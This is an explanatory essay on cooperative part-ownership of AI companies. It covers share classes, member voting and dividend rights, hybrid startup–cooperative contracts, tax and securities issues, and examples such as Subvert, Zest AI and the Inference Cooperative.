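# Cooperative Part-Ownership of AI Companies: What Members Own and What Their Votes Decide

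## Companies, cooperatives and the rights that come with ownership

In cooperative part-ownership of an AI company, the company issues some of its shares to a cooperative whose members use the company's products or contribute work or data to them. Founders and investors typically hold the rest. Because the cooperative holds its shares on the members' behalf, they own part of the company indirectly and can influence it only through the cooperative's votes.

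Cooperative part-ownership responds to the complaint that a handful of companies own the models people increasingly rely on and run them for shareholders' profit first. The Inference Cooperative, a small member-governed AI service, makes this complaint on its home page, *AI, governed together*. Making users part-owners seems a direct remedy, but how much it would help depends on the rights the law attaches to a share and to a cooperative membership, which are quite different kinds of property. As of December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have a cooperative of its users among its shareholders, so most of the evidence comes from small AI cooperatives and older industries.

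### Shares, boards and charters

A corporation is a business that the law treats as a person separate from its owners, so it can own property, sign contracts and hold shares in other corporations. Its owners hold shares in it, and their rights depend on the law of the state where it incorporated and on its charter, the founding document that Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation. This section uses Delaware law because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, operates under it. A company can divide its shares into classes, each with its own votes, dividends or vetoes. If it has more than one class, the Delaware Code requires its charter to state how many shares of each class it may issue. The charter also describes the powers and rights of each class.

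Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board of directors, not its shareholders, manages the business or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware. Shareholders elect the directors, normally every year and with one vote per share. They must also consent to some major transactions, but otherwise have little say between elections. Delaware's courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly.

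Two of the board's powers matter a good deal to a small shareholder. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows directors to declare dividends but does not generally oblige them to, so a profitable company may pay its owners nothing for years. It also allows directors to issue new shares, up to the number in the charter. Suppose a cooperative owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the board sells 100 new ones to an investor. The cooperative's stake falls from a tenth of the company to a twentieth, which is called dilution. Dilution need not make the cooperative poorer, since the company now has the investor's money, but in this example it halves the cooperative's share of the vote.

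A share carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to dividends and to part of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Control rights allow the holder to elect directors, approve or block decisions, obtain information and sue. The two go together in a company with one class of shares, but a charter can separate them because Delaware permits classes with full votes, limited votes or none.

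Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing largely separates voting power from the right to dividends. All the Class A shares, the kind offered to the public, will together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a separate company, will carry the other 50.1%. An investor who bought every Class A share would receive all the dividends on those shares, but the founders could still outvote that investor on any general shareholder matter.

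Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits for it to promote. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This gives outsiders little claim on the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors owe those people no duty merely because the company affects them, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. PBC status also doesn't determine who votes, so founders, trustees, ordinary investors or a cooperative could each control a PBC, depending on its charter.

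### What a cooperative member owns

*Co-op 101*, an introduction from the US Department of Agriculture, notes that "cooperative" has no universally accepted definition. This section uses the one it offers, which is a business owned and democratically controlled by the people who use its services, who share its benefits on the basis of use. Members may be consumers, as in a food co-op, or suppliers, such as farmers who sell their crops together.

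The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles* is the cooperative movement's standard statement of who may join. The current text, from 1995, opens membership without discrimination to anyone able to use a cooperative's services and willing to accept the responsibilities of membership. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Alliance's *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), would also open membership to people who contribute to the services. That addition is useful for AI because some people with a stake in a model supplied data or code and may never have paid for a subscription.

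Each member normally has one vote, however much they have paid in. This is the main difference from a corporation, where a person who buys a thousand shares usually gets a thousand votes. Baldwin explains in *Legal Sourcebook For California Cooperatives* (2004) that voting members in California must have equal power, except in cooperatives made up of other cooperatives, and that members cannot vote by proxy. A cooperative may still create a class of members with no vote.

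Dues at the Inference Cooperative start at $5 a month. Every member gets the same $15 monthly credit for using AI models and the same seat in governance, whether they pay $5 or $20. Schneider (2026), the cooperative's founder, argues in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* that inference, which means running a trained model to answer a query, suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use and it needs no large upfront investment.

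If a cooperative takes in more than it spends, it can return the surplus to members as a patronage dividend, paid in proportion to each member's business with it. If it returns a surplus of $200,000, a member who accounted for a thousandth of the cooperative's sales gets $200, and a member who bought nothing that year gets nothing, even though both paid the same to join. The cooperative often pays part of the dividend in cash and keeps the rest as equity in the member's name, to redeem later.

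A cooperative membership does not usually grow in value. A corporate share gains value because it carries a claim on future profits that its owner can sell. A cooperative membership generally lacks both features. Putting in more capital does not bring a larger share of the surplus, and members often cannot transfer a membership at all, as SARE, a US sustainable-farming program, notes in its guide to cooperatives. The Oklahoma State University Extension's *Understanding Cooperative Equity* explains that when a cooperative pays out refunds it kept back, it usually pays their original face value, without any share of the growth since. If the cooperative returns membership money, it likewise returns the original amount. In California it may not return that money at all unless its articles or bylaws provide for redemption.

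Much of a cooperative's growth goes into reserves that the members own collectively and no individual can withdraw. These reserves made up about 40% of the equity of US agricultural cooperatives in 2017, according to figures cited by Oklahoma State University Extension. If the cooperative closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to members in proportion to their use of it over a past period, typically around six years. A person who left ten years earlier gets none of it. Because closing the cooperative is the only way to get at the money, large reserves can tempt current members to liquidate a healthy one.

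Suppose 10,000 members each pay $100 to join a cooperative, which spends the $1 million on shares in an AI company. If the shares rise in value to $50 million, that is $5,000 per member on paper. Under ordinary cooperative rules, though, a member who leaves gets back only the $100, plus any refunds in their name. The gain stays with the cooperative until it sells shares or receives dividends and then decides to distribute the money. Founders can adopt more generous terms, but Baldwin notes that if members have an interest in capital beyond what they contributed, the articles or bylaws must state how the cooperative values that interest. A cooperative that promises to buy members out at the full value of its AI shares may have to sell those shares to keep the promise.

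### From user to cooperative to corporation

Direct equity means company shares registered in the name of the person who benefits from them, or held for that person's account by someone else, such as a stockbroker's nominee. Indirect equity is an interest in a company through another body, such as a cooperative or a trust, that is the legal shareholder. In a cooperative-corporate hybrid, a cooperative holds shares alongside founders or investors, so the users' equity is indirect.

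A user is a legal owner of the cooperative and holds a membership in it, along with a share certificate in some cooperatives. The cooperative, not the user, is the legal shareholder in the corporation. The corporation's stock ledger lists the cooperative once as a registered holder, however many members it has. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, that ledger is the only evidence of who may vote in person or by proxy at a shareholders' meeting.

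In Baldwin's account of officers' traditional duties, the cooperative's president votes its shares in other corporations, under the control of the cooperative's board, unless the board directs otherwise. Members therefore influence the company's AI models only indirectly. They elect the cooperative's board, the board supervises the president, the president votes for directors of the AI company, and those directors choose the executives who decide what to build. The cooperative can give members a more direct say through pass-through voting, a rule that it must vote its shares as the members instruct. Without such a rule, members who dislike how the president voted can do little except elect a different board next time.

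The AI company's board decides whether to pay a dividend. If it does, the cooperative receives the money and decides whether to distribute it to members, save it or spend it on cheaper service. Patronage dividends are based on members' business with the cooperative, whereas a dividend from an AI company comes from owning shares. Oklahoma State University Extension notes that cooperatives often put profits from non-member business into collective reserves. Income from AI shares might well go there too, unless the bylaws provide for another use.

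### Customer, member-owner, shareholder

A customer of an AI company has the rights set out in the contract and in consumer law. A Claude subscriber, for example, can insist on the service they paid for and can cancel. Spending more does not give a subscriber a vote, the right to inspect the accounts or a share of the profits.

A member-owner belongs to a cooperative and so owns part of it, and indirectly part of whatever it owns. Member-owners can demand from the cooperative a vote, notice of meetings and a proper share of any surplus it distributes according to members' use of it. Baldwin reports that in California a fifth of the members can force a written ballot on a proposal, and that one way for a cooperative to show it expelled a member fairly is to give fifteen days' notice, reasons and a chance to reply. If the cooperative holds shares in an AI company, its members ordinarily have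 no more rights against that company than any other customer has.

Shareholders have some rights they can enforce directly against the company. Holders of voting shares may vote for directors, and if the company goes too long without an annual meeting, any shareholder may ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one. A shareholder with a proper purpose may also inspect board minutes and financial statements. Delaware extends this inspection right to registered holders and to people whose shares are held by a nominee or in a voting trust. A cooperative that bought shares for itself is ordinarily neither a nominee nor a voting trust for its members, so a member who wanted to see the AI company's minutes would have to persuade the cooperative to ask. Even a shareholder cannot normally insist on a dividend or a particular product.

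### Four ways to divide the rights

A cooperative can own part of a company alongside founders and investors, which gives users an organized voice in it. Members can also own the whole business. Co-op News' *Co-op Congress* reports that Melissa Terras described this approach at the 2026 UK Co-op Congress, using the example of Transkribus, an AI service that transcribes handwriting for half a million users. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can leave control with trustees or founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes an independent trust at Anthropic that will elect most of the board, while the co-founders keep a majority of votes on other matters. Shares can also go to individuals or to a public fund. Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026) discusses proposals of this kind from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Senator Bernie Sanders.

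## The case for a cooperative as one shareholder among several

Advocates of the cooperative-corporate hybrid point to a weakness in each kind of business. Cooperatives struggle to raise money because investors want shares that can rise in value, and a cooperative membership usually can't. Subvert, a music marketplace owned by its artists, labels and supporters through a cooperative, told its members in early 2025 that raising enough capital as a cooperative alone would be prohibitively difficult. Startups can raise money, but according to Subvert's *Why a co-op*, they end up extracting value from the communities they serve and selling to the highest bidder.

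In a hybrid, the corporation sells shares to investors and pays for the product, while the cooperative organizes the users and holds a stake for them. The cooperative can keep that stake when the founders and early investors sell theirs. This lets the company raise money from investors instead of relying on users' $5 dues, without requiring those investors to put money into a business where everyone has one vote.

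### A startup and a cooperative under one contract

The lawyer Jason Wiener describes one version, which he calls the "TechCo and Co-op Marriage", in *New Models for #platformcoop Design, Part 4*. The TechCo is an ordinary startup, such as a Delaware corporation or public benefit corporation, which owns the software and can raise venture capital. The Co-op organizes the users and owns the data that flows through the platform. The two sign a contract, which Wiener calls a pre-nuptial agreement, and the TechCo can also issue shares to the Co-op. Wiener was writing about online platforms in general, but under the same split an AI company might own the model while the cooperative owns the users' conversations and corrections.

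The TechCo also benefits, because the Co-op tests its prototype and pays a monthly fee before a startup would normally have any regular income. In *New Models for #platformcoop Design, Part 5*, Wiener compares the arrangement to a startup with a large institutional customer among its shareholders. He thinks outside investors might see the Co-op's stake as lowering their risk and so accept a lower return, though he names no investor who has done so. He also recognizes that the contract could deter venture capitalists who hope for enormous gains, so much of the hybrid's design depends on how much protection users can get without losing investors.

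Upside, KPMG and Orrick's *Cooperatives* (2023) bases its case for cooperatives on incentives. It addresses "web3" companies, which run online networks on blockchains and often issue tradable tokens to users. A token holder can gain simply by waiting for the price to rise, whereas a cooperative pays its members according to how much they take part, so they gain by using and strengthening the network. KPMG, an accounting firm, and Orrick, a law firm, both have services to sell to companies that adopt the idea.

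### When founders might share ownership

Founders and investors would have to agree to all this. Mannan and Schneider address that problem in "Exit to Community", a chapter of Mannan's *The emergence of democratic firms in the platform economy* (2022). In startup language, an exit is the point at which founders and investors cash out. The chapter cites a study of 3,600 venture-backed companies, which found that within ten years of founding, 40% had been acquired by another business and 17% had listed on a stock market. Mannan and Schneider propose a third kind of exit, in which ownership passes to the people who depend on the company, while founders and early investors still make a modest gain.

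The argument is partly about timing. Businesses with many kinds of owner can cost more to govern, and a young company may have to change its plans several times before it finds customers. It could therefore begin with a few owners who can decide quickly, and become accountable to its users once they rely on it. Users may need that accountability by then, since leaving a social network means losing contacts and a reputation they can't take elsewhere. This part of the argument is weaker for chatbots because a subscriber can switch to a rival fairly easily, though a business that has built its software around one model may find it harder.

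Mannan and Schneider offer three routes. A company can transfer its stock to a perpetual purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated purpose instead of enriching named people. It can also reorganize as a federation or turn its stock into digital tokens. None of these gives a user cooperative a minority of the shares, so the chapter supports the hybrid's aims more than its legal form. They also observe that venture funding makes investor ownership very difficult to change, which is a warning for anyone who plans to share ownership later. A cooperative that receives shares at the founding avoids some of that difficulty.

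*Exit to Community* (Alleyne, Canon and colleagues, 2020), a primer that Schneider also co-wrote, gives founders and investors more reasons to agree. Shared ownership could help a company keep its staff and customers, and it could let investors get their money out of companies that suit neither a sale nor a stock-market listing. Founders who don't want to share ownership might face boycotts or lose customers. This way of getting money out would probably matter less to investors in a company like Anthropic, which already plans a listing.

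The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, contains the proposals closest to frontier AI. It suggests that a lab could set up a council of experts and members of the public, possibly with a seat on the company's board. An outside organization could hold a golden share, which would let it veto particular violations of the company's mission. *Shared Code* also recommends cooperative ownership of shared infrastructure, citing Visa as a precedent. Visa began as a cooperative of the banks that used its payment network and later moved to investor ownership.

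*Shared Code* proposes a council that would give the public a voice in a lab but no claim on its profits. It does not propose a user cooperative as a shareholder. A cooperative with ordinary shares would have both a vote and a right to any dividends. *Shared Code* warns that a company that delays creating a trust may find its existing governance too entrenched to change. A lab that waited to bring in a cooperative would presumably face the same resistance.

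### Forming the cooperative

The founders first choose which law to form the cooperative under, mainly by deciding whether to admit investors. A limited cooperative association (LCA) is a legal form that admits both users and investors. Its patron members use the business, buy from it or contribute to it, while its investor members supply capital. Wiener notes that an LCA may or may not give investor members votes.

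Colorado, six other states and Washington, D.C., have adopted laws based on the Uniform Limited Cooperative Association Act, a model statute, according to Upside, KPMG and Orrick. A cooperative can organize under Colorado law and operate elsewhere, much as companies across the United States incorporate in Delaware. Subvert's cooperative is a Colorado limited cooperative association.

Minnesota has one law for each approach. According to *A Guide to Starting a Business in Minnesota* (2026), the state's traditional statute, Chapter 308A, lets only users hold equity and requires one vote per member. Chapter 308B, which dates from 2003, allows investor members, who may receive up to 85% of the profits, leaving as little as 15% for users. It also allows investors and users to vote as separate blocs. Chapter 308B is more flexible, but cooperatives formed under it face more complicated tax and securities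 law.

A hybrid needs investor members less than a standalone cooperative does, because investors can buy shares in the corporation. If they also join the cooperative, users no longer have an organization of their own. The LCA may therefore be less useful in a hybrid, serving mainly to let the company itself join the cooperative.

The founders then write bylaws on who may join, how members vote, who sits on the board and how to measure each member's use. Membership can be free or carry a fee. Upside, KPMG and Orrick suggest that the cooperative could verify users' identities and require active participation. An AI service would especially need the identity check, because one person could otherwise open many accounts and vote with each.

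### Issuing shares in both directions

Before taking shares in a company, a cooperative should check that the company owns something valuable. Upside, KPMG and Orrick advise founders to gather the software, contracts and other productive assets into a parent company, so that all its shareholders benefit from the same business. Wiener's design instead leaves the users' data with the cooperative. A parent company that owns everything lets the cooperative share in the value of all the assets, but keeping the data also gives it control of something the company needs, which could give it bargaining power even with very few shares.

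The cooperative can accept shares as payment for services to the company, or buy them from the company, the founders or the investors. In the paper's model, the cooperative starts with less than half the company and buys more as the network grows. Founders and early investors can then sell to the users over time without needing to find an outside buyer. The shares are securities, so the sale has to qualify for an exemption from registration, such as those for wealthy or sophisticated buyers.

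Wiener lists several forms the stake could take:

- **Common shares**, the ordinary kind that founders hold. The company can issue them outright, as if the cooperative were a co-founder, or release them over time to encourage it to stay.
- **Preferred shares**, the kind that venture investors usually buy. They often entitle the holder to get its money back before common shareholders receive anything.
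- **A warrant**, which is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. It costs the cooperative little at the start, and becomes valuable if the share price rises above the fixed price.

Whether the cooperative holds common or preferred shares can matter a good deal when someone buys the company. Suppose investors paid $40 million for preferred shares that make up half of an AI company, while the founders hold 40% and the cooperative holds 10%, both in common shares. If a buyer pays $50 million, the investors can typically take their $40 million first. The founders and the cooperative split the remaining $10 million in proportion to their shares, so the cooperative gets $2 million instead of the $5 million that would be a tenth of the price. If the buyer paid $500 million, the investors would get more by converting their shares to common, and the cooperative would receive a full tenth,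 or $50 million.

Wiener also proposes ownership in the other direction, with the TechCo joining the Co-op either as a patron that supplies it with software or as an investor member. The TechCo would then receive patronage dividends, and the Co-op could defer part of what it owes for software and pay it later in that form. The TechCo might also get votes and a seat on the Co-op's board, which Wiener counts as a benefit because it aligns the two businesses. For users this looks like a risk, because the company would have a say in the cooperative that is supposed to represent them against it. An investor membership without votes would avoid this problem and keep most of the financial link.

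### The contract, board seats and vetoes

A well-drafted contract can give a lot to even a cooperative with very few shares, because the company has to keep it whether or not the cooperative wins a shareholder vote. Wiener's pre-nuptial agreement guarantees the Co-op access to the technology through a licence to the source code, its own copy of the system or a connection to the TechCo's copy. If the TechCo wants to sell any of its assets, the Co-op gets the first chance to buy them. The agreement also sets out which administrative and management services the TechCo will provide.

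The TechCo can end the agreement for good commercial reasons, but must then pay the Co-op enough to find another supplier or build a replacement. Wiener would make it cheaper to leave once both businesses are mature. An AI agreement would need to define the technology with particular care, because developers replace their models often. A licence to one named model could be worth little a year later unless it also covered the model's successors.

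The cooperative's influence over the election of directors depends on the size of its stake and on what the company's charter reserves for it. A charter or shareholder agreement could guarantee it a board seat. Wiener suggests a golden share that would let the Co-op block a takeover or sale for a limited period, give it part of the proceeds, or both. He would let the stake range from nominal to controlling, depending on how much the company can give away and still attract investors.

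### How money reaches the members

Upside, KPMG and Orrick acknowledge that a young company will probably pay no dividends for years. They expect the cooperative to allocate any dividends it receives to members according to their participation, and to do the same with its part of the proceeds if someone buys the company.

Members have equal votes in the cooperative, but they would not receive equal amounts of money. If a cooperative measured participation by spending on an AI service, a business that spends $50,000 a year would get over 200 times as much as a person who spends $240. The paper mentions an alternative scoring system, with points for activities such as commenting on a social network. An AI company could similarly reward people who correct a model's mistakes, though it would have to guard against users who submit worthless corrections to earn points.

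Cooperatives have a tax advantage. An ordinary corporation pays tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. Under Subchapter T of the US tax code, a cooperative can generally deduct the patronage dividends it pays to members. It can pay these dividends in cash or partly as written notices, a sort of IOU. Members generally owe tax on what they receive, but may owe none on a refund of personal or household spending. So a person who uses a chatbot at home might keep the whole refund, while a company that uses it for business would count the refund as income.

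The deduction covers profits that come from patronage, which Upside, KPMG and Orrick describe as members' transactions with the cooperative or the parent company. Dividends on shares in an AI company don't fit that description well, because they come from ownership. If the tax authorities treated them as investment income, the cooperative could owe tax on money it passed on to members. The same profit could then be taxed at the AI company, at the cooperative and as members' income. A rebate on members' subscriptions, paid through the cooperative, would probably qualify more easily.

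Wiener's own firm notes in *A Fairer Society (AFS)*, its account of a worker-owned group it advised, that US tax and entity law was not written for cooperative structures with several entities, and that few precedents exist.

### When a membership might count as a security

Securities law makes it difficult for a company to offer stock to many users, and part of the hybrid's appeal is that the company can bring them in without doing so. A security is an investment that the issuer must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, unless an exemption applies. Under the Howey test, which US courts use for unusual arrangements, a scheme is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

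Cooperatives argue that their members join to use the business and that they benefit from their own participation in it. Upside, KPMG and Orrick report that the SEC has accepted this argument in dozens of no-action letters, including for a residential water company, a cooperative of audiologists and a sugar beet processor. In a no-action letter, SEC staff state that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. Such a letter reassures the business that asked for it and others like it, but it doesn't bind the courts.

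Members generally can't sell their memberships, which also helps. If nobody can resell a membership, nobody can buy one to speculate on its price.

James Wigginton, an Orrick lawyer who worked on the 2023 paper, later tried to get firmer rules. In Orrick's *Creating an SEC Safe Harbor for DAO Memberships*, a 2025 podcast, he describes a proposal that he and others took to the SEC's Crypto Task Force. It concerns decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups that make decisions through tokens and software. A DAO membership would not count as a security if it met three conditions:

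- The member could not transfer it, or could transfer it only to other members.
- The member's dividends came only from the member's own efforts.
- The member was a verified customer or supplier of the business.

A cooperative that held shares in an AI company could easily meet the first and third conditions, but the second is harder. If the company's value multiplied because its researchers built a better model, a payout from the cooperative would come largely from the researchers' efforts, even if the cooperative divided the money according to members' use. People who paid $100 to join because they expected the AI company to grow would look a lot like investors. Advertising that promised "a share of the AI boom" could make this worse by inviting people to expect a profit.

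State law can be another obstacle. Upside, KPMG and Orrick warn that California uses a "risk capital" test, and that founders should take particular care if they sell memberships to fund new products. Yet their paper suggests that a cooperative could use membership fees to buy shares from the parent company, which could then spend the money on new products. It would be safer to keep the fee nominal and have the cooperative earn its shares through services, because members would have little money at risk and a regulator would have less reason to see the cooperative as an investment scheme.

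### How close existing ventures come

The nearest examples in AI come from US lending. Credit unions are financial cooperatives owned by their depositors, and several of them own part of Zest AI, a Los Angeles company whose software helps lenders decide who should get a loan. Zest AI became a credit union service organization in 2021, which required it to show that it primarily served credit unions and that at least one of them owned part of it (CU Times, *Fintech Zest AI Becomes a CUSO*, 2021). In November 2025, four credit unions and the bank Citi, all customers of Zest AI, led an investment in the company (Zest AI, 2025).

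A depositor at SchoolsFirst Federal Credit Union, one of the four, owns part of a cooperative that owns part of an AI company alongside conventional investors, as the advocates describe. In some cases, a fund sits between the credit union and the company. Zest AI also took money from the Curql Fund, a venture fund for the credit union industry (Zest AI, 2021). The related Curql Collective brings together over 130 credit unions, according to Navy Federal (2025), which joined that year.

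People join a credit union for a different purpose, though, such as a savings account or a car loan, and probably few of them know that it owns shares in Zest AI. The credit union buys the software, which assesses its members' loan applications. Members may therefore want things from the software that the credit union doesn't, such as a clearer explanation of a refusal. Credit unions also share ownership of the company with much larger investors. Insight Partners put in $200 million in 2024, according to Fortune's *Zest AI snags $200 million growth investment from Insight Partners* (2024).

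Other credit unions have pooled their efforts in service organizations. One tied to Scienaptic AI, another lending-software company, had 13 partners, nearly all of them credit unions, according to a release on Business Wire. Filene Research Institute's *CUltivate* describes a service organization that the institute formed with Vertice AI and Vizo Financial to offer an AI model trained on credit union material. These ventures suggest that cooperatives will invest in AI when they need it for their own business, but we can't infer from them whether users of a general chatbot would organize to do the same.

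Subvert comes much closer to the legal design, but it sells music. It launched publicly in May 2026 and has over 22,000 members, according to Co-op News' *Subvert co-operative* (2026). Subvert's *The model* explains that the cooperative employs the workers and runs the marketplace, while a Delaware PBC with no employees owns the brand and the code. The cooperative owns all of the PBC's founding shares, and investors can buy only non-voting shares. Subvert's users therefore control the PBC, whereas in a typical hybrid the cooperative would be one shareholder among several and could be outvoted.

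Subvert offered investors unusual terms in early 2025, when it sought $365,000 to cover six months of work. They would get shares at a 25% discount if Subvert later sold equity. If it decided not to, it could repay them four times their money as a debt, and they would never own a share. The repayment option would let members keep control, but leading AI developers would find it hard to repay four times the sums they raise.

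Memri is a cooperative in Europe that works on AI tools for personal data. People can join by investing or by contributing to its products, and they vote on which projects to pursue. Because investors and contributors belong to the same body, Memri is closer to a limited cooperative association than to a cooperative that holds shares in another company.

Schneider, who co-wrote *Shared Code* and both versions of *Exit to Community*, did not use a hybrid for his own AI venture. The Inference Cooperative gives its members access to models built by others. Some run on renewable power, and some run in encrypted systems where the cooperative can't read the conversations. The cooperative avoids the cost of training a model, which would be the main reason to bring in a corporation and its investors. Its members can choose among models, but as customers they have no say in how developers train new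 ones.

### Two boards with different duties

The most obvious objection to a hybrid is that it creates two boards with conflicting duties. The company's directors must look after the company and its shareholders, while the cooperative's directors must look after its members. The company's directors may have good reason to raise the price of its AI service, for example, and the cooperative's directors may have good reason to object. A person who sits on both boards has a conflict of interest whenever the two bodies negotiate, and may learn things on one board that the other is not entitled to know.

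Advocates answer that the two sides can settle the likely disputes in advance, by contract. For example, under Subvert's published draft *Intellectual Property License and Platform Distribution Agreement*, the corporation gives the cooperative an exclusive and perpetual licence to the software. The corporation can end the licence only for serious causes, such as fraud, bankruptcy or a major breach that the cooperative fails to fix within 60 days, and not for a commercial disagreement over fees.

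A formula sets what investors receive. Each year, the cooperative pays the corporation a percentage of its cash flow after investment and additions to reserves. The percentage equals the investors' share of the company, initially 20.56%, so a cash flow of $5 million would produce a payment of $1,028,000. The corporation deducts taxes and limited expenses and passes the rest to investors. The cooperative's board alone decides how much to keep in reserve, so it can reduce the payment, but it must explain why if reserves exceed six months of operating costs.

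The draft also provides for deadlock between the two boards, which must both approve the cooperative's budget. The corporation covers the gap between what the cooperative needs and what it expects to have. In one of the contract's examples, the cooperative needs $12 million for its costs and reserves and expects to have $8 million, so the corporation pays $4 million. If the boards can't agree, the corporation repeats last year's payment, adjusted for inflation. This keeps the service running but could leave it badly short of money if it is growing fast. If the previous payment in that example had been $1 million, 3% inflation would raise it to only $1.03 million, instead of the $4 million needed. Other disputes go to negotiation, then mediation, then binding arbitration.

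Subvert instead uses one elected board for both entities. That makes deadlock unlikely, but the conflict remains because the same people approve a contract for both sides. To give investors some protection, the draft requires the consent of a majority of the investor shares for most amendments and lets holders of a tenth of those shares have an accountant check the payments once a year. Changes to the core financial terms also need a vote of the cooperative's members.

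In a hybrid where the cooperative held a minority stake in an AI company, the users would be the weaker party, so these protections would have to serve them instead. The cooperative would need the right to inspect the figures and to block changes to the contract. Terms on price, access and payments are fairly easy to write down. A clause on what a future model should refuse to do, or when the company should delay releasing one, would be much harder to draft, so on those matters the cooperative would have to rely mainly on its votes and any veto it had negotiated.

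## The case for full member ownership

Some advocates of cooperative AI want members to own and govern the whole business, because a cooperative with a minority of the shares can lose every vote to founders and investors. Trebor Scholz is a prominent supporter of platform cooperatives, online businesses that belong to their workers or users, such as New York's Drivers Cooperative. In *Cooperative AI?* (October 2025), Scholz and Tortorici treat ownership as the root of the problem with corporate AI. They argue that calls for transparency and public participation are only "polite suggestions" while someone else owns the infrastructure. The essay doesn't discuss minority shareholdings, but its reasoning also applies to them. If a user cooperative with a tenth of the votes asked an AI company to keep its prices down, the other owners could refuse.

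A veto only partly addresses this. The golden share that Wiener proposed would let a cooperative hold up a takeover, but it couldn't make the company cut a price, move its servers to renewable power or drop a model that users dislike. To force changes like these, users need a majority of the votes or a contract that already requires them.

Scholz and Mark Esposito go further in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They want workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions to own AI's infrastructure "layer by layer", including the data centers, instead of renting it from the companies that dominate it now. Very few AI cooperatives come near that standard.

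Scholz and Tortorici do allow for other owners. They think the most plausible path is for cooperatives to share governance with public institutions and grassroots movements, and they suggest offering city governments non-controlling stakes in return for resources and legitimacy. Members would keep control and the outside partner would hold a minority stake, the reverse of the hybrid. They also concede that full member ownership doesn't settle who counts as a member. At Mondragon, the Basque network of worker cooperatives, most of the workforce is outside the cooperative structure.

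### Serving a model and training one

Schneider, who has supported several kinds of shared ownership, makes a more practical case for a fully member-governed service. His argument depends on the service needing little capital. If members can pay for the whole business themselves, they have no reason to give investors control of it.

The case for full member ownership depends on which part of the AI business the cooperative enters. A developer that trains a large model must pay for chips, data and researchers before it has any users, and it loses the money if the model turns out badly. A cooperative that serves a finished model can rent computing power as members use it. Serving 10,000 members costs far more than serving 100, but the larger membership also brings in more dues.

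A cooperative doesn't have to train its own model, because some developers release open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Schneider, in *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, notes that these models are often only months behind the leading ones, and judges them good enough for most students and researchers. In June 2026, he proposed that universities form a cooperative, pay to use it and elect its board. It would start on rented servers and provide services at cost. Schneider thinks its price per user could match what universities pay in their deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but he used AI tools to produce his financial projections and says he "cannot fully stand behind" them.

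A cooperative can manage costs that rise with use only if its income rises too. If 100 members of the Inference Cooperative all paid the minimum $5 a month and used their whole $15 credit, the cooperative would take in $500 and provide $1,500 worth of AI. It can avoid that shortfall if enough members pay more or leave some of their credit unused. It also sells extra credit to heavy users. The Inference Cooperative reports that many members pay $15, and it expects it will need to change the scale as usage grows.

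Growth could also bring back the need for capital. Schneider's university cooperative might eventually own data centers, which it would first have to build or buy. Members could instead supply the machines. Graze describes an experiment called co/core, which would assemble a cooperative computing network from idle computers. Co/core had only one exchange running, and its developers warned people not to trust it with confidential work.

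### Members who govern but hold no equity

Schneider registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026 and had a basic chatbot service running within a day or two. His first charter gave him all the power, but required that to change once the cooperative had 50 members. It reached that number in about a month. Schneider reports that the members then agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. They also decide on prices and on which models to offer.

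This follows, on a small scale, the timing that Mannan and Schneider recommend for startups. The founder committed to a specific number of members, and the cooperative had no investors to buy out when it reached that number. A company that promises to share ownership "when the time is right" can keep putting it off.

Legally, though, the Inference Cooperative is a project of Metagov, a nonprofit that researches online governance. As its fiscal sponsor, Metagov provides the project's legal home and receives money on its behalf. Members get a vote and AI credit, but no equity. If the service became valuable, they would have no shares to sell and no claim on the proceeds. Schneider considers the restrictions of nonprofit law an advantage because they lock in the project's capital and mission.

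So the members have control rights but no cash-flow rights, and "full member ownership" describes their position only loosely. Their control also depends on Metagov respecting the charter. Schneider manages the cooperative and helps lead Metagov, so members who dismissed him would need Metagov's cooperation. That may not matter much while the cooperative is small and its members meet on video calls. A cooperative with thousands of members would have more reason to become a separate legal entity.

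The Public AI Inference Utility is harder to classify. Schneider, who advised its founders, calls it a consumer cooperative, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility* lists it as a nonprofit project with Metagov as its parent organization. Its team, Public AI, names Metagov as its fiscal sponsor, and its funders include Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

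According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the Utility gives people access to models built by public institutions, including Apertus from Switzerland. Its interface is open source, so anyone can inspect or copy it. But Public AI does not appear to have published rules on who counts as a member or what members vote on, and until it does, the Utility supports the case for public AI more than the case for member ownership.

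Public AI also relies on computing power donated by companies and institutions around the world, according to its *Become a Model Partner*. Jourdan (2026), in *Behind the scenes*, describes how staff at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, helped the team work out how many clusters of machines Apertus would need. Donations make the service cheap to start, but a donor can stop giving, and users have no vote at Amazon.

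### How far control reaches without training

Members of a serving cooperative can make decisions that matter to them, such as insisting on renewable power or privacy, or replacing a model that gets worse. Schneider suggests that universities could write standing instructions that make a chatbot teach students instead of just handing them answers. A cooperative with enough skill could also fine-tune an open-weights model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

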